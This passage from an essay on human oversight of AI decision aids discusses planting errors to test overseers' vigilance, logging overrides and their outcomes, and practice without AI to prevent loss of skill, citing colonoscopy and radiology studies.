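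Planted errors may make overseers look better at catching errors than they usually are. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and the organisation plants errors in another 2%, overseers see three times as many errors as usual and may become more alert. That could be a benefit if the planting continues, but the radiology experiments show only that the method can measure vigilance. Telling overseers the correct answer straight after each decision would give them the quick feedback that skilled intuition requires and keep planted errors from affecting real patients or customers.

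### Override logs

Meehl asked how often people are right when they insist that a case is an exception, and an organisation can find out by logging overrides and their outcomes. The studies of bail judges and sales planners depended on such records. For each case, the log should include the model's output, the person's judgement before seeing it, the final decision and what happened next. It also has to include cases where the person agreed with the model, or nobody can tell which of its errors they let through.

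These records accumulate slowly. An organisation needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to reliably distinguish someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time from someone who is right half the time. At two overrides a week, collecting 200 takes almost two years, and the model may change in the meantime. Pooling several people's overrides is faster but hides the differences between them.

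Some organisations also ask for a written reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, while Green notes that researchers have yet to evaluate written justifications. Requiring them could discourage careless overrides, but also overrides based on gut feelings. Organisations should therefore let people log "something seems wrong" as a reason, so that they can find out how often that feeling is right. Doctors might still hesitate to write it down if a patient's lawyer could later read it.

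### Regular practice without the AI

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI turned off and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. The case for the audits is stronger, because they would detect a loss of skill whatever its cause. Nobody in this debate has shown that the practice prevents such a loss. The Polish doctors were already doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the loss was real, that amount of practice was not enough to prevent it.

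Turning off a useful AI also has a downside for patients. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. At those rates, a day of 14 colonoscopies without AI would leave about two more patients with undetected adenomas, though most of the extra adenomas AI finds are small. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this downside and, because the answers are known, would also show each doctor what they had missed.
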